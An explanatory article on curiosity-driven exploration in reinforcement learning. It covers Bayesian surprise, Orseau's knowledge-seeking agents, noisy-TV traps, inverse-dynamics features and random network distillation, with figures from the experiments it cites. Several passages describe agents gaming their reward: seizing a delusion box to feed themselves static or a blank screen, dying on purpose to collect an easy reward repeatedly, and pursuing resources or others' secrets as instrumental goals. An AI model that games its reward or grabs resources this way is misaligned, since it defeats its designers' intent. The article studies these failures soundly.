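Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi named Bayesian surprise in the 2000s while studying what attracts people's gaze. They defined it by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, so the same event can surprise one person and not another. Researchers on artificial curiosity have not always distinguished it from prediction error. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) discusses both under the heading of surprise. The two can differ completely. An agent that knows a coin is fair gets 1 bit of surprisal from every toss but no Bayesian surprise, because neither result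 changes its beliefs.

The total information gain an agent can expect is also limited. If it starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses, it needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information to identify the true one. It can't expect to gain more than that, no matter how long it runs or how many noisy TVs it encounters.

### A hundred steps with two coins and a lever

Three sources show how prediction error and information gain differ. The first is a fair coin that the agent knows to be fair. The second is a lever that always produces the same light, which the agent initially considers equally likely to be red or green. The third is a coin of unknown bias, and the agent initially considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely.

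The fair coin gives 1 bit of surprisal on every toss but no information gain. The lever gives 1 bit of each on the first pull and neither after that.

When a coin's bias is unknown, the agent considers heads and tails equally likely on the first toss, so its prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. If it knew the bias, the entropy would be between 0 bits, for a coin that always lands the same way, and 1 bit, for a fair coin. The average over all possible biases is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.721 bits. The first toss therefore provides an average of 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits of information about the bias.

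For 100 tosses, the agent's average total surprisal is the entropy of the whole sequence. With this prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and so is every order in which a given number of heads can occur. The entropy is

$$\log_2 101 + \frac{1}{101}\sum_{k=0}^{100} \log_2 \binom{100}{k} \approx 6.658 + 68.218 = 74.876 \text{ bits}$$

An agent that knew the coin's bias would still have an average total surprisal of 72.135 bits over 100 tosses. An agent that doesn't know the bias averages about 2.74 bits more, which is how much it can learn about the coin from those tosses.

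Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each correct prediction. For comparison, the table also shows its expected score if it always bets on the likelier result.

| Source, used 100 times | Surprisal (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin known to be fair | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Lever with one unknown, fixed result | 1 | 1 | 99.5 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 74.9 | 2.7 | 73.8 |

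If each agent had to commit to one source, the surprisal-maximiser would toss the fair coin, the only source from which it could learn nothing. The prediction-seeker would pull the lever, and the information-seeker would toss the coin of unknown bias.

The information-seeker's choice is also temporary. The first ten tosses of the unknown coin supply 1.23 of the 2.74 bits, and the hundredth toss supplies about 0.007. If the agent could switch freely, it would pull the lever once, toss the unknown coin 99 times and end up with about 3.7 bits. In a larger world it would leave the coin much sooner for something it knew less about. An agent rewarded for surprisal has no such reason to leave. After 1,000 tosses the unknown coin has yielded about 726 bits of surprisal and only 4.4 bits of information, and each new toss still yields about 0.72 bits of surprisal.

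### Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau developed the knowledge-seeking agent further in a solo paper, *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). An ordinary reinforcement learner depends on rewards that a teacher has to define, but Orseau's agent needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. He proved that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the agent eventually behaves optimally by that standard, whereas AIXI does not always do so by its own standard. Because Orseau's agent has no other goal, it also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and using what it already knows.

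Orseau's 2011 work contains two versions of the utility function, and both reward improbable observations. One is minus the probability that the agent's beliefs gave to what it observed. The other is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is the surprisal. The agents that use them are now called the Square and Shannon agents, because their expected utilities involve the sum of squared probabilities and Shannon's entropy, respectively. The Square agent's utility is never above zero, while the Shannon agent's grows without limit as events get rarer.

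Neither formula subtracts the aleatoric part. This does no harm in a deterministic world. If every hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome, the average remaining entropy is zero and information gain equals expected surprisal. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise also agree for each observation. If an outcome fits hypotheses that hold a quarter of the total weight, its surprisal is 2 bits. Observing it multiplies the weight of each surviving hypothesis by four, so the Bayesian surprise is also 2 bits. The lever in the example above is deterministic in this way.

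The equality does not hold in a random environment. In a 2013 interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. He said it may mistake noise for information and become addicted to it, and so might stare at a detuned television forever.

By its own beliefs, such an agent is learning. It considers only worlds without chance, so its best explanation of the static is a very long program that contains every picture in order. Each new picture rules out all the programs that had a different picture in that position, and there are always more programs to rule out. The designers can see that this is counterfeit utility, but the agent cannot, because it has no hypothesis under which the pictures are random.

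The repair changes both the utility function and the hypotheses. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined KL-KSA (Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent), an agent whose hypotheses may include chance and whose utility is the reduction in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. They show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading into traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which is demanding for an agent that learns only from its own experience.

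The KL-KSA's utility for an observation is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty, which can differ from the observation's Bayesian surprise. If an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses and then sees something that brings it back to fifty-fifty, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1, so its utility is −0.53. The Bayesian surprise of the same observation is +0.74, because the agent's beliefs changed a lot. The two measures have the same average before the observation arrives, so an agent planning its next action would make the same choice with either. However, an agent trained on the reward from each observation would receive very different rewards under the two measures.

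Information gain can also be useful to an agent whose final goal is something else. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore. By default it maximises reward, as AIXI does. When its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, it seeks information for a while and then returns to maximising reward. AIXI alone can stop exploring too early, whereas BayesExp eventually performs as well as the best policy on average. A television that the agent knows to be random can't trigger this exploration, but it could keep triggering it forever if the agent used surprisal instead of information gain.

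### The noisy tile

Aslanides and his colleagues also built small, approximate versions of these agents, which can be run in a browser on his website *AIXIjs*. The agents move through a maze of 10 by 10 tiles and can sense only whether the tiles next to them are walls. One tile dispenses reward three-quarters of the time. To choose an action, an agent simulates 600 possible futures, each six steps long.

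In one demonstration, a tile near the start emits random observations from a set so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents watch the tile for the rest of the run. The KL-KSA ignores it and explores the maze normally, since nothing the tile emits can change its beliefs about the maze. The tile was designed as a trap, so the demonstration illustrates the theory but doesn't measure how common such traps are.

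The agents also differ in mazes without the special tile, where the only randomness comes from the reward dispenser. The table gives the average share of the maze each agent had visited after 200 steps, over 50 runs. In one condition, the agent knew the layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was. In the other, it had to learn both.

| Agent | Layout known | Layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
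| KL-KSA | 77% | 99% |
| Square | 66% | 87% |
| Shannon | 66% | 73% |

When the layout was unknown, the KL-KSA was clearly ahead. Part of the Shannon agent's deficit arises because its utility has no upper limit. The planning method needs to know the range of utilities in advance, so Aslanides and colleagues had to pick a limit arbitrarily.

The results for the known layout vary much more between runs, and they show a limit of information gain. Once the KL-KSA finds the dispenser, it has ruled out all its hypotheses but one. Because it values only observations that distinguish between its hypotheses, it then has no preference among actions and wanders at random, possibly with a third of the maze unvisited. The Square and Shannon agents stay on the dispenser because it is the last unpredictable thing in the maze.

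In this maze, the noise and the reward came from the same tile, so staying there was also the best way to collect reward, and an agent's score would not have shown that it was addicted to noise. The Square and Shannon agents even earned more than an agent with the same hypotheses that was trying to maximise reward. That agent should have done at least as well, and its shortfall remains unexplained.

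### A delusion box that produces static

The noisy tile belongs to the environment. With a delusion box, an agent could make its own noise.

Ring and Orseau's argument that a knowledge-seeking agent will avoid the box assumes that the agent knows what its own program will output. Hibbard (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent will avoid the box only if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict the real environment. If the box can run a genuinely random program, the agent has a reason to use it.

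Uniform random noise is the best possible input for the 2011 agent. Suppose there are 16 possible observations and the agent looks ten steps ahead. If the box picks observations uniformly at random, every possible history has a probability of 16⁻¹⁰, or about one in a trillion. The agent is designed to minimize the average probability of its history, and for a fixed number of possible histories that average is lowest when all are equally likely. No real environment can score better, however much there is to discover in it. The agent would therefore program the box to produce static and never observe anything else.

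An agent that seeks information gain has no use for a box full of static, just as it has no use for a noisy television. Once the agent knows how the box works, all its remaining hypotheses give the same probabilities for the output of a program it wrote itself. The entropy of its prediction then equals the average entropy under the hypotheses, so the information gain, which is the difference between them, is zero. Using the box would also block observations of the real world, from which the agent could still learn something.

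The prediction-seeking agent fails in the opposite direction, by using the box to make its observations monotonous. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use. They think the comparison fits this agent better than the reinforcement-learning agent, which can fake its reward while still observing the rest of the world. An agent ends up with a blank screen if it is rewarded for predictability and static if it is rewarded for unpredictability, and it can produce either without learning anything.

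Hibbard doubts that the knowledge-seeking agent's resistance to the box helps much with other kinds of agent, because its utility function is very specialised and designers usually want an agent to do something besides learn. He also warns that the agent remains prone to unintended instrumental actions, meaning behaviour that helps an agent pursue almost any utility function, such as acquiring resources or uncovering other people's secrets. Because its utility comes from learning about the world, it would have little reason to respect anybody's privacy.

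### What the results assume

All these results apply to an agent whose hypotheses include the true world, which Aslanides calls the realizable case. The subtraction in the formula for information gain removes only the randomness that the hypotheses predict.

Now suppose an agent watching the same fair coin considers only fixed sequences of 100 results, all 2¹⁰⁰ of them equally likely. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining sequences. Each sequence predicts the next result with certainty, so the average entropy under the hypotheses is zero and the information gain is 1 bit per toss, or 100 bits in total. The information gain was 0 bits for the agent that knew the coin was fair. Replacing surprisal with information gain therefore makes no difference for an agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic.

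The reverse mistake makes an agent incurious. If it gives zero probability to every hypothesis except that the coin is fair, no run of heads will change its mind. Its expected information gain is zero even if the coin has two heads, so it will ignore something it could have learned in a few tosses. A broad set of hypotheses protects against both errors, but considering them all can take too much computation. Even a maze of 6 by 6 tiles with only two types of tile has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and his colleagues avoided listing them, either by varying only the location of the dispenser or by treating each tile separately. The version of KL-KSA that considers every computable world cannot run on a real computer.

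The results also assume that the agent updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This matters for a simulated television whose pictures come from a deterministic generator. Suppose the generator starts from a secret 32-bit number. An ideal Bayesian agent that knew how the generator worked could learn at most 32 bits from watching. Once it had identified the number, it could predict every later picture and would leave.

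A neural network trained on those pictures will almost certainly never find the number, so the pictures are noise to it. But each picture may still change its weights slightly. If the designers measure changes in belief by changes in the weights, the agent can keep receiving Bayesian surprise from the screen while learning nothing from it.

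## Experiments in which noise captured curious agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors in 1990, and about a year later he described how noise would trap such an agent. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005), he wrote that his first design had "optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

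### The diagnosis of 1991

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that receives a bonus when its forward model (the paper's "world model") makes prediction errors. The controller gets "bored" with anything the model learns to predict but keeps going back to anything random. Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvements in the model's predictions instead of errors.

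He tested this with an agent in a world of 100 states that reacted to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. This supports the remedy, but the published comparison did not include an agent rewarded for raw error, so it did not test whether such an agent would get stuck.

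*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes both the screen of white noise and the opposite problem, an agent that always stays in the dark. By then the warning was 16 years old, but researchers were still using raw prediction errors as rewards, partly because improvement in prediction is hard to measure. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it.

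### Features that leave out the background

Pathak and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the agent had to predict. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. It can never predict the pixels, so it stays curious about the leaves forever, although they make no difference to it. The researchers wanted the agent's features to cover only things it can control and things that can affect it, such as a car somebody else is driving.

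To get such features, they trained a network on a different task, inverse dynamics. The network encodes the observations before and after an action as two lists of features, φ(x_t) and φ(x_{t+1}), and predicts from them which action the agent took. Moving leaves don't help with this prediction, so the network isn't trained to encode them. The forward model predicts these features instead of pixels, and its error is the bonus.

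This should work against passive noise, which happens whatever the agent does, and later researchers found that inverse-dynamics features can learn to filter it out. These features were less effective against noise triggered by the agent's own actions.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues tested curiosity as the only reward on a much larger scale. Their 54 environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two physics simulations (an ant-like robot and a juggling paddle), a two-player version of *Pong* and two versions of the nine-room maze. They used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

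They also withheld the signal that a game had ended. In some games, an agent can score well just by staying alive, so the signal would have leaked information about the task. Without it, dying takes the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen often enough to predict well. The agents therefore tended to avoid dying. There may have been exceptions, since the news site Quartz reported that an agent would sometimes die on purpose to see the "Game Over" screen.

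The researchers compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained random network did so in 70%. An appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel, the agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

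High scores were only a by-product of seeking the bonus, however, and in some games a higher bonus did not bring a higher score. In ordinary *Pong*, the games kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces, not points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit and began cycling randomly through background colours. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play.

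None of the games showed the effect that Schmidhuber had predicted, so Burda and colleagues built an environment to produce it.

### A television in the maze

In the nine-room maze, agents usually learned to reach the goal when given a curiosity bonus and never found it without one. They could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The researchers then added a television to the maze and a fifth action, which changed the channel at random.

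The television drastically slowed learning for agents with either inverse-dynamics or random features, though some of them learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz that an agent could leave the television, but only when its surroundings seemed more interesting than whatever might be on next. That fits the idea that the agent compares two bonuses, and leaves for a corridor only while the corridor is unfamiliar enough to produce a larger prediction error than the television.

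Since the maze and the learning algorithm were the same with and without the television, either the television or the extra action must have caused the delay. The experiment does not separate the two, because it had no version in which the fifth action did nothing or in which the television changed channels by itself. The curves also average only three runs.

The experiment doesn't show whether the agent wanted the bonus or had only learned a habit of changing the channel. To find out, the researchers would have had to stop the television from producing the bonus and see what the agent did.

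### Why the remote control gets past the filter

Inverse-dynamics features were meant to ignore things like television static, but they didn't help here because the agent had a remote control. A picture that flickers on its own gives no clue about what the agent has just done. When the picture changes only if the agent presses a button, a change shows that the agent pressed it, so the network has to encode enough of the picture to notice the change.

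The forward model must then predict features that depend on which picture comes up next, and it can't. In principle, the network could encode only that the picture had changed, which the forward model could predict perfectly from the action. But training the network to identify the action doesn't penalize it for keeping the other details.

The filter removes noise that the agent cannot influence but lets through noise that the agent can produce at will. The second kind is worse for exploration because the agent doesn't have to look for it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) also treats the remote control as a known weakness of these features, and its tests include a natural trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*.

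### A doorway in Montezuma's Revenge

Another case appeared in a normal game the same year. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a new bonus on six Atari games with sparse rewards. The games used "sticky actions", sometimes repeating the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves.

For comparison, they ran an otherwise identical agent whose bonus came from a forward model. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player explores a dungeon of connected rooms, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near a boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room.

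Sticky actions add a little randomness everywhere, but the squared error shows why a doorway pays so much better than the middle of a room. Say the agent crosses with probability p, and the features of the two possible outcomes are a distance D apart. The best prediction is the weighted average of the two, which lies pD from one outcome and (1 − p)D from the other. The average squared error is therefore

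$$(1-p)\,(pD)^2 + p\,\big((1-p)D\big)^2 = p(1-p)\,D^2$$

More training cannot reduce this error. In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so D is small. At a doorway, it replaces the whole screen. If that makes D ten times as large, the reward there is 100 times as large for the same amount of randomness.

The table shows the final average scores of the agent with the forward-model bonus and of the same learning algorithm without any bonus.

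| Game | No bonus | Forward-model bonus |
|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the forward-model bonus scored much lower than the agent without a curiosity bonus, while the agent with the new bonus, random network distillation, reached 8,152. Burda and colleagues saw similar oscillation in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. But in *Venture*, the forward-model bonus raised the score from 0 to 1,712, so randomness doesn't ruin this kind of bonus in every game.

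The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* also seems to conflict with the 54-environment study, in which adding a small curiosity bonus raised the average score in the same game from 1,783 to 2,505. The two experiments differed in several ways, and their length may matter. The earlier agents trained for 100 million frames, while most experiments in the later paper ran for nearly 2 billion. A long run gives the agent time to use up the real novelty, and the doorway may then be the best remaining source of bonus.

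In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) ran BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error agent, on *Montezuma's Revenge* with and without sticky actions. The agent explored the dungeon well without sticky actions, but made no progress with them when curiosity was its only reward. Adding the game score helped only slightly. The agent and its bonus were the same in both cases, so the randomness of the sticky actions must have been responsible.

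### Firing at the walls

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found another case by accident. They were testing an agent with inverse-dynamics features in randomly generated 3D mazes, using the standard set of actions, one of which fires a weapon. The agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. They wrote that it "learns to entertain itself", but they observed only the repeated firing, which reinforcement alone could explain.

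They also removed all task reward and measured how much of the maze each agent covered. The curious agent scored 72 on this measure, compared with 191 for an agent that received no reward of any kind and so acted at random. The curious agent's coverage rose early in training and then declined.

With the weapon removed, the curious agent still did worse than the random one, scoring 87 against 217. From the videos, Savinov and colleagues suspected that the agent was getting stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most. If so, the views were hard for the forward model to predict but not random, and Schmidhuber had warned that this difficulty could cause the same trouble as noise.

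The alternative they propose pays for distance instead of surprise. A network learns to judge whether two observations are within a few steps of each other. During an episode, the agent stores past observations in a memory and compares each new one with them. The bonus is

$$b = \alpha\,(\beta - C)$$

where C is close to 1 if the new observation is within easy reach of something in the memory and close to 0 if it is not. In the maze experiments β was 0.5, so only observations with C below 0.5 earned a positive bonus. The view after firing a shot is one step away from the view before it, so firing should earn nothing. With this bonus, the agent scored 475 for coverage.

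### A screen of static in the corner of the eye

Savinov and colleagues then tested the agents against noise by filling the lower right quarter of their view with a simulated television. In one version, the screen showed new static at every step. In another, the static changed only when the agent used a special action. The agents had two minutes to reach the goal as often as possible and earned 10 points each time. In the harder task, they always started some distance from the goal.

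| Agent | Easier task: no screen | Passive static | Triggered static | Harder task: no screen | Passive static | Triggered static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 27.0 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Prediction error | 23.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Distance from memory | 26.2 | 18.7 | 14.8 | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Paid for each new place | 56.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

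These are averages over 30 runs. On the easier task, the prediction-error agent lost about two-thirds of its score, but the agent with no bonus lost more than half, and static can't attract an agent that earns nothing for surprise. The last agent in the table, whose bonus for visiting new locations was based on its true coordinates, also lost about a third. Much of the loss must therefore have come from something other than capture by noise, probably the difficulty of learning to see when a quarter of the view is static.

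The harder task gives better evidence that noise attracted the agent. Without the screen, the agent scored 11.2 points with the prediction-error bonus and 8.6 without it. With passive static, it scored 6.0 with the bonus and 8.7 without it.

The results for passive and triggered static are harder to interpret. If inverse-dynamics features filter out only passive noise, the prediction-error agent should have done clearly better with passive static, but its scores were almost the same with both kinds. The filter may not have worked well enough in these mazes, or the perceptual problem may have hidden the difference. The distance-based agent did worse with triggered static on both tasks, and so did the agent with no bonus, perhaps because the extra action wasted some of its time.

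In another version of the television, the special action showed a random animal picture from a fixed set. The distance-based agent was more robust than the others, but its score on the easier task still fell from 19.8 with 3 pictures to 13.1 with 30.

### Three kinds of noise in one maze

Jarrett and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by measuring exploration directly. Their agents had no task reward and could see only a small area around themselves. To cross the maze, the agents had to pass four blocks, and the researchers counted how many they passed. BYOL-Explore passed all four without noise.

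In the first noisy version, the blocks moved back and forth at random. This noise was passive because the agent couldn't influence it, but the agent could choose whether to stay near the blocks. It rarely got beyond the second block, so being able to choose its position was enough for the noise to capture it.

In the second version, each frame had a 25% chance of being covered by random pixels, wherever the agent was. BYOL-Explore explored poorly, although in theory the noise should have done no harm. If noise adds the same average amount c to the bonus at every step, it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, which leaves their ranking unchanged. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and c equal to 1, every policy gains 100. Jarrett and colleagues attribute the poor exploration to the size of the noise, which swamped the errors from everything else in the maze. A policy that finds something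 new may gain only a point or two on top of the 100, and a learning algorithm that estimates returns from noisy samples can easily miss such a small difference.

In the third version, the random pixels appeared only when the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore was trapped immediately and kept choosing to do nothing.

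## Random network distillation as a repair

The forward-model agent that got stuck at a doorway in *Montezuma's Revenge* was a comparison case in Burda and colleagues' paper on a different bonus, random network distillation (RND). RND still rewards prediction error, but the agent predicts something that does not involve chance.

### A prediction problem without chance

RND uses two neural networks, and both take the latest screen as input. The target network starts with random weights and never trains. It turns each screen into a list of numbers, which have no meaning but are always the same for the same screen. The predictor network trains to output the same list, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two:

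$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

f is the target network and f̂ is the predictor. A forward model has to predict the next screen, whereas the RND predictor receives that screen as input and only has to match the target network's output for it.

During training, 128 copies of the game run in parallel. After every 128 steps, the policy trains to collect more bonus and more points, and the predictor trains on a random quarter of the new screens. Burda and colleagues left out the rest so that running more copies wouldn't make the bonus disappear faster. The predictor's error shrinks on screens it has trained on and on similar ones, so familiar places give a smaller bonus.

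They tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose. The experiment also answers the objection that a good enough predictor would copy the target network exactly, so that nothing would register as novel again, because ordinary training did not make the predictor generalise that far.

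The method needs to normalise both its observations and its bonus. The target network can't adapt to its inputs, so if they are badly scaled it may give nearly the same output for every screen. The method therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. A randomly acting agent plays briefly beforehand to supply the first averages. The bonus also varies in size between games and during training, so the method divides it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns. When the bonus shrinks everywhere, this divisor can shrink too, so small leftover errors may still influence the agent.

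### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. Only one of them, a lack of similar training examples, is a good reason to explore.

| Source of error | Forward model | RND |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor has seen few similar examples | Present | Present, and the reason the bonus works |
| The thing to predict is random | Present | Removed |
| Information is missing, or the model is too limited | Present | Removed |
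| Training fails to find the best predictor | Present | Present |

In RND, the target's output depends only on the screen, which the predictor also sees, so neither randomness nor missing information causes prediction error. Designers can also give the predictor an architecture able to represent the target network, so the model is not too limited.

After a few visits, an RND agent at the doorway is familiar with both rooms. Its predictor then matches the target network on whichever screen appears, so the agent no longer earns intrinsic reward there.

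The target network doesn't have to be random for this to work. Burda and colleagues also tried a bonus based on how badly a network reconstructs a compressed version of the screen, another task whose correct answer doesn't depend on chance. An agent with this bonus did better than one with no bonus, but worse than one with RND.

### What it achieved in 2018

The agent kept separate estimates of its future points and its future bonus. The estimate for points stopped at "game over", but the one for the bonus carried on into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If she fails, she only has to replay the early part of the game, so an agent that treated "game over" as the end of all future novelty would be too cautious. They ended the points estimate at "game over" because an agent could otherwise gain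 counterfeit utility from the game's own score by collecting an easy reward near the start, dying on purpose and repeating this forever.

| Game | RND | Best earlier method | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
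| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

The result for *Montezuma's Revenge* attracted the most attention. As far as Burda and colleagues knew, RND was the first method to beat the average human at this game without using human demonstrations or reading the game's internal state. Results on the other games were more mixed. On *Gravitar*, RND did not consistently beat the same algorithm without a bonus, and on *Pitfall!* it found no positive reward.

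They also trained agents on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the bonus alone. In the best setting, four runs out of five reached a best return of 6,700, and one run explored 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The agents scored points because they needed objects such as keys to reach new rooms. Their scores were not consistently high because picking up the same key again soon stopped being novel.

With the game's reward and 1,024 parallel copies, the average return rose to 10,070. A longer run with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms and finished the first level once. Results differed widely between runs, which Burda and colleagues attribute to discrete choices such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room.

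Finishing the level requires planning that the bonus did not encourage. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key opens only one door. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to leave two easier doors closed, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. The agent did this only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not long-term plans.

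### Ten channels or endless static

RND does not reward the agent for failing to predict which screen comes next, but it still rewards any screen unlike those the predictor has trained on. A noisy television can therefore keep attracting the agent only if it keeps showing screens unlike its earlier ones.

Suppose a television has ten channels, each showing one picture, and each press of the remote picks a channel at random. If the bonus for a picture starts at 1 and halves each time the agent sees it, one channel can give at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the whole television at most 20. The total bonus from a forward model's prediction error has no such limit. If the features of any two channels are a distance of 1 apart, the best prediction is the average of all ten, and the squared error is 0.45 on every press, however long the model trains.

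Now suppose the television draws fresh static each time, so the agent never sees the same picture twice. The predictor learns what static is like in general, and the bonus settles at, say, 0.3 per picture.

| Presses | Forward model, ten channels | RND, ten channels | RND, fresh static |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 3 |
| 100 | 45 | 19.9 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 20.0 | 300 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. With ten channels, the RND agent's bonus for watching fades and it moves on. With static, it will leave only while something else gives a bonus above 0.3, and in a maze of limited size every other bonus eventually falls below that.

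The size of RND's bonus for static depends on the networks. *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* (2020) uses RND's leftover prediction error to measure how varied a set of images is. A set of random-noise images scored far lower than photographs from a single category, presumably because the networks respond similarly to different screens of static. A television showing an endless supply of new photographs might hold an agent longer than one showing static.

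Even a small bonus for noise can be enough to attract an agent once the rest of the world is familiar. *Curiosity-Critic* tests agents on a 30 by 30 grid. In the learnable half, each cell always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while in the other half every visit produces a new random pattern. An RND agent that received the patterns as input spent 22.3% of its time in the learnable half early in training, but only 1.3% in the last 5,000 of 35,000 steps. An agent that moved at random spent 42.6% of those last steps there.

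A second RND agent received only the row and column of its cell. Its bonus fell with repeated visits, as a count-based bonus would, and it spent 52.8% of the last steps in the learnable half. It avoided the trap only because the designers had kept the noise out of its input. It still spent almost half of those steps in cells with nothing to learn, since a place can be new to the agent whether or not its contents are learnable.

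Two other tests give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses *MountainCar*, a simulated car on a hilly track, and adds an action that freezes the car and replaces what the agent observes with random numbers. The RND agent covered 45.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed without this action and 28.0% with it. Some of that loss would occur even if the noise did not attract the agent, because choosing the action by chance also freezes the car. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent trained to reach a particular goal.

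### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed another odd behaviour, which they called "dancing with skulls". Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

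Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they may be rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience, and the predictor would then still make larger errors on them. This fits one recorded episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle.

This accounts better for why the agent would start dancing than for why it would continue. Each jump over the skull gives the predictor another example, so the bonus for jumping should fall. Perhaps the positions of the skull and the player combine into so many slightly different screens that the predictor takes a long time to learn them. Or perhaps the bonus becomes tiny, and the agent keeps dancing because nothing else it can reach gives a larger one. Burda and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. The designers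 wanted the bonus to lead the agent to new rooms, so by their standards most of the bonus it gets from a skull it can already jump over is counterfeit.

### Where the bonus does not track visits

Even without noise, RND's bonus does not always track the number of visits. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao et al., 2024) describes two forms of this "bonus inconsistency". Before training, every state is equally new, but the random networks' outputs differ more for some states than others, so the bonuses are uneven. After long training, the prediction errors are so small that the bonus hardly distinguishes often-visited states from rarely visited ones.

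*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, showed the unevenness directly by tracking the bonus for five states as the number of visits to each increased. RND gave clearly different bonuses to states with the same number of visits.

Both teams solved this by making the target random again, but with randomness they controlled. In Fang and colleagues' version, each visit to a state draws a new target from a bell curve with a known mean μ and variance σ². The best the predictor can do is to output the average of all the draws so far. After n visits, the expected squared distance between that average and the true mean, for each number in the output, is

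$$E\big[(\hat f_n - \mu)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

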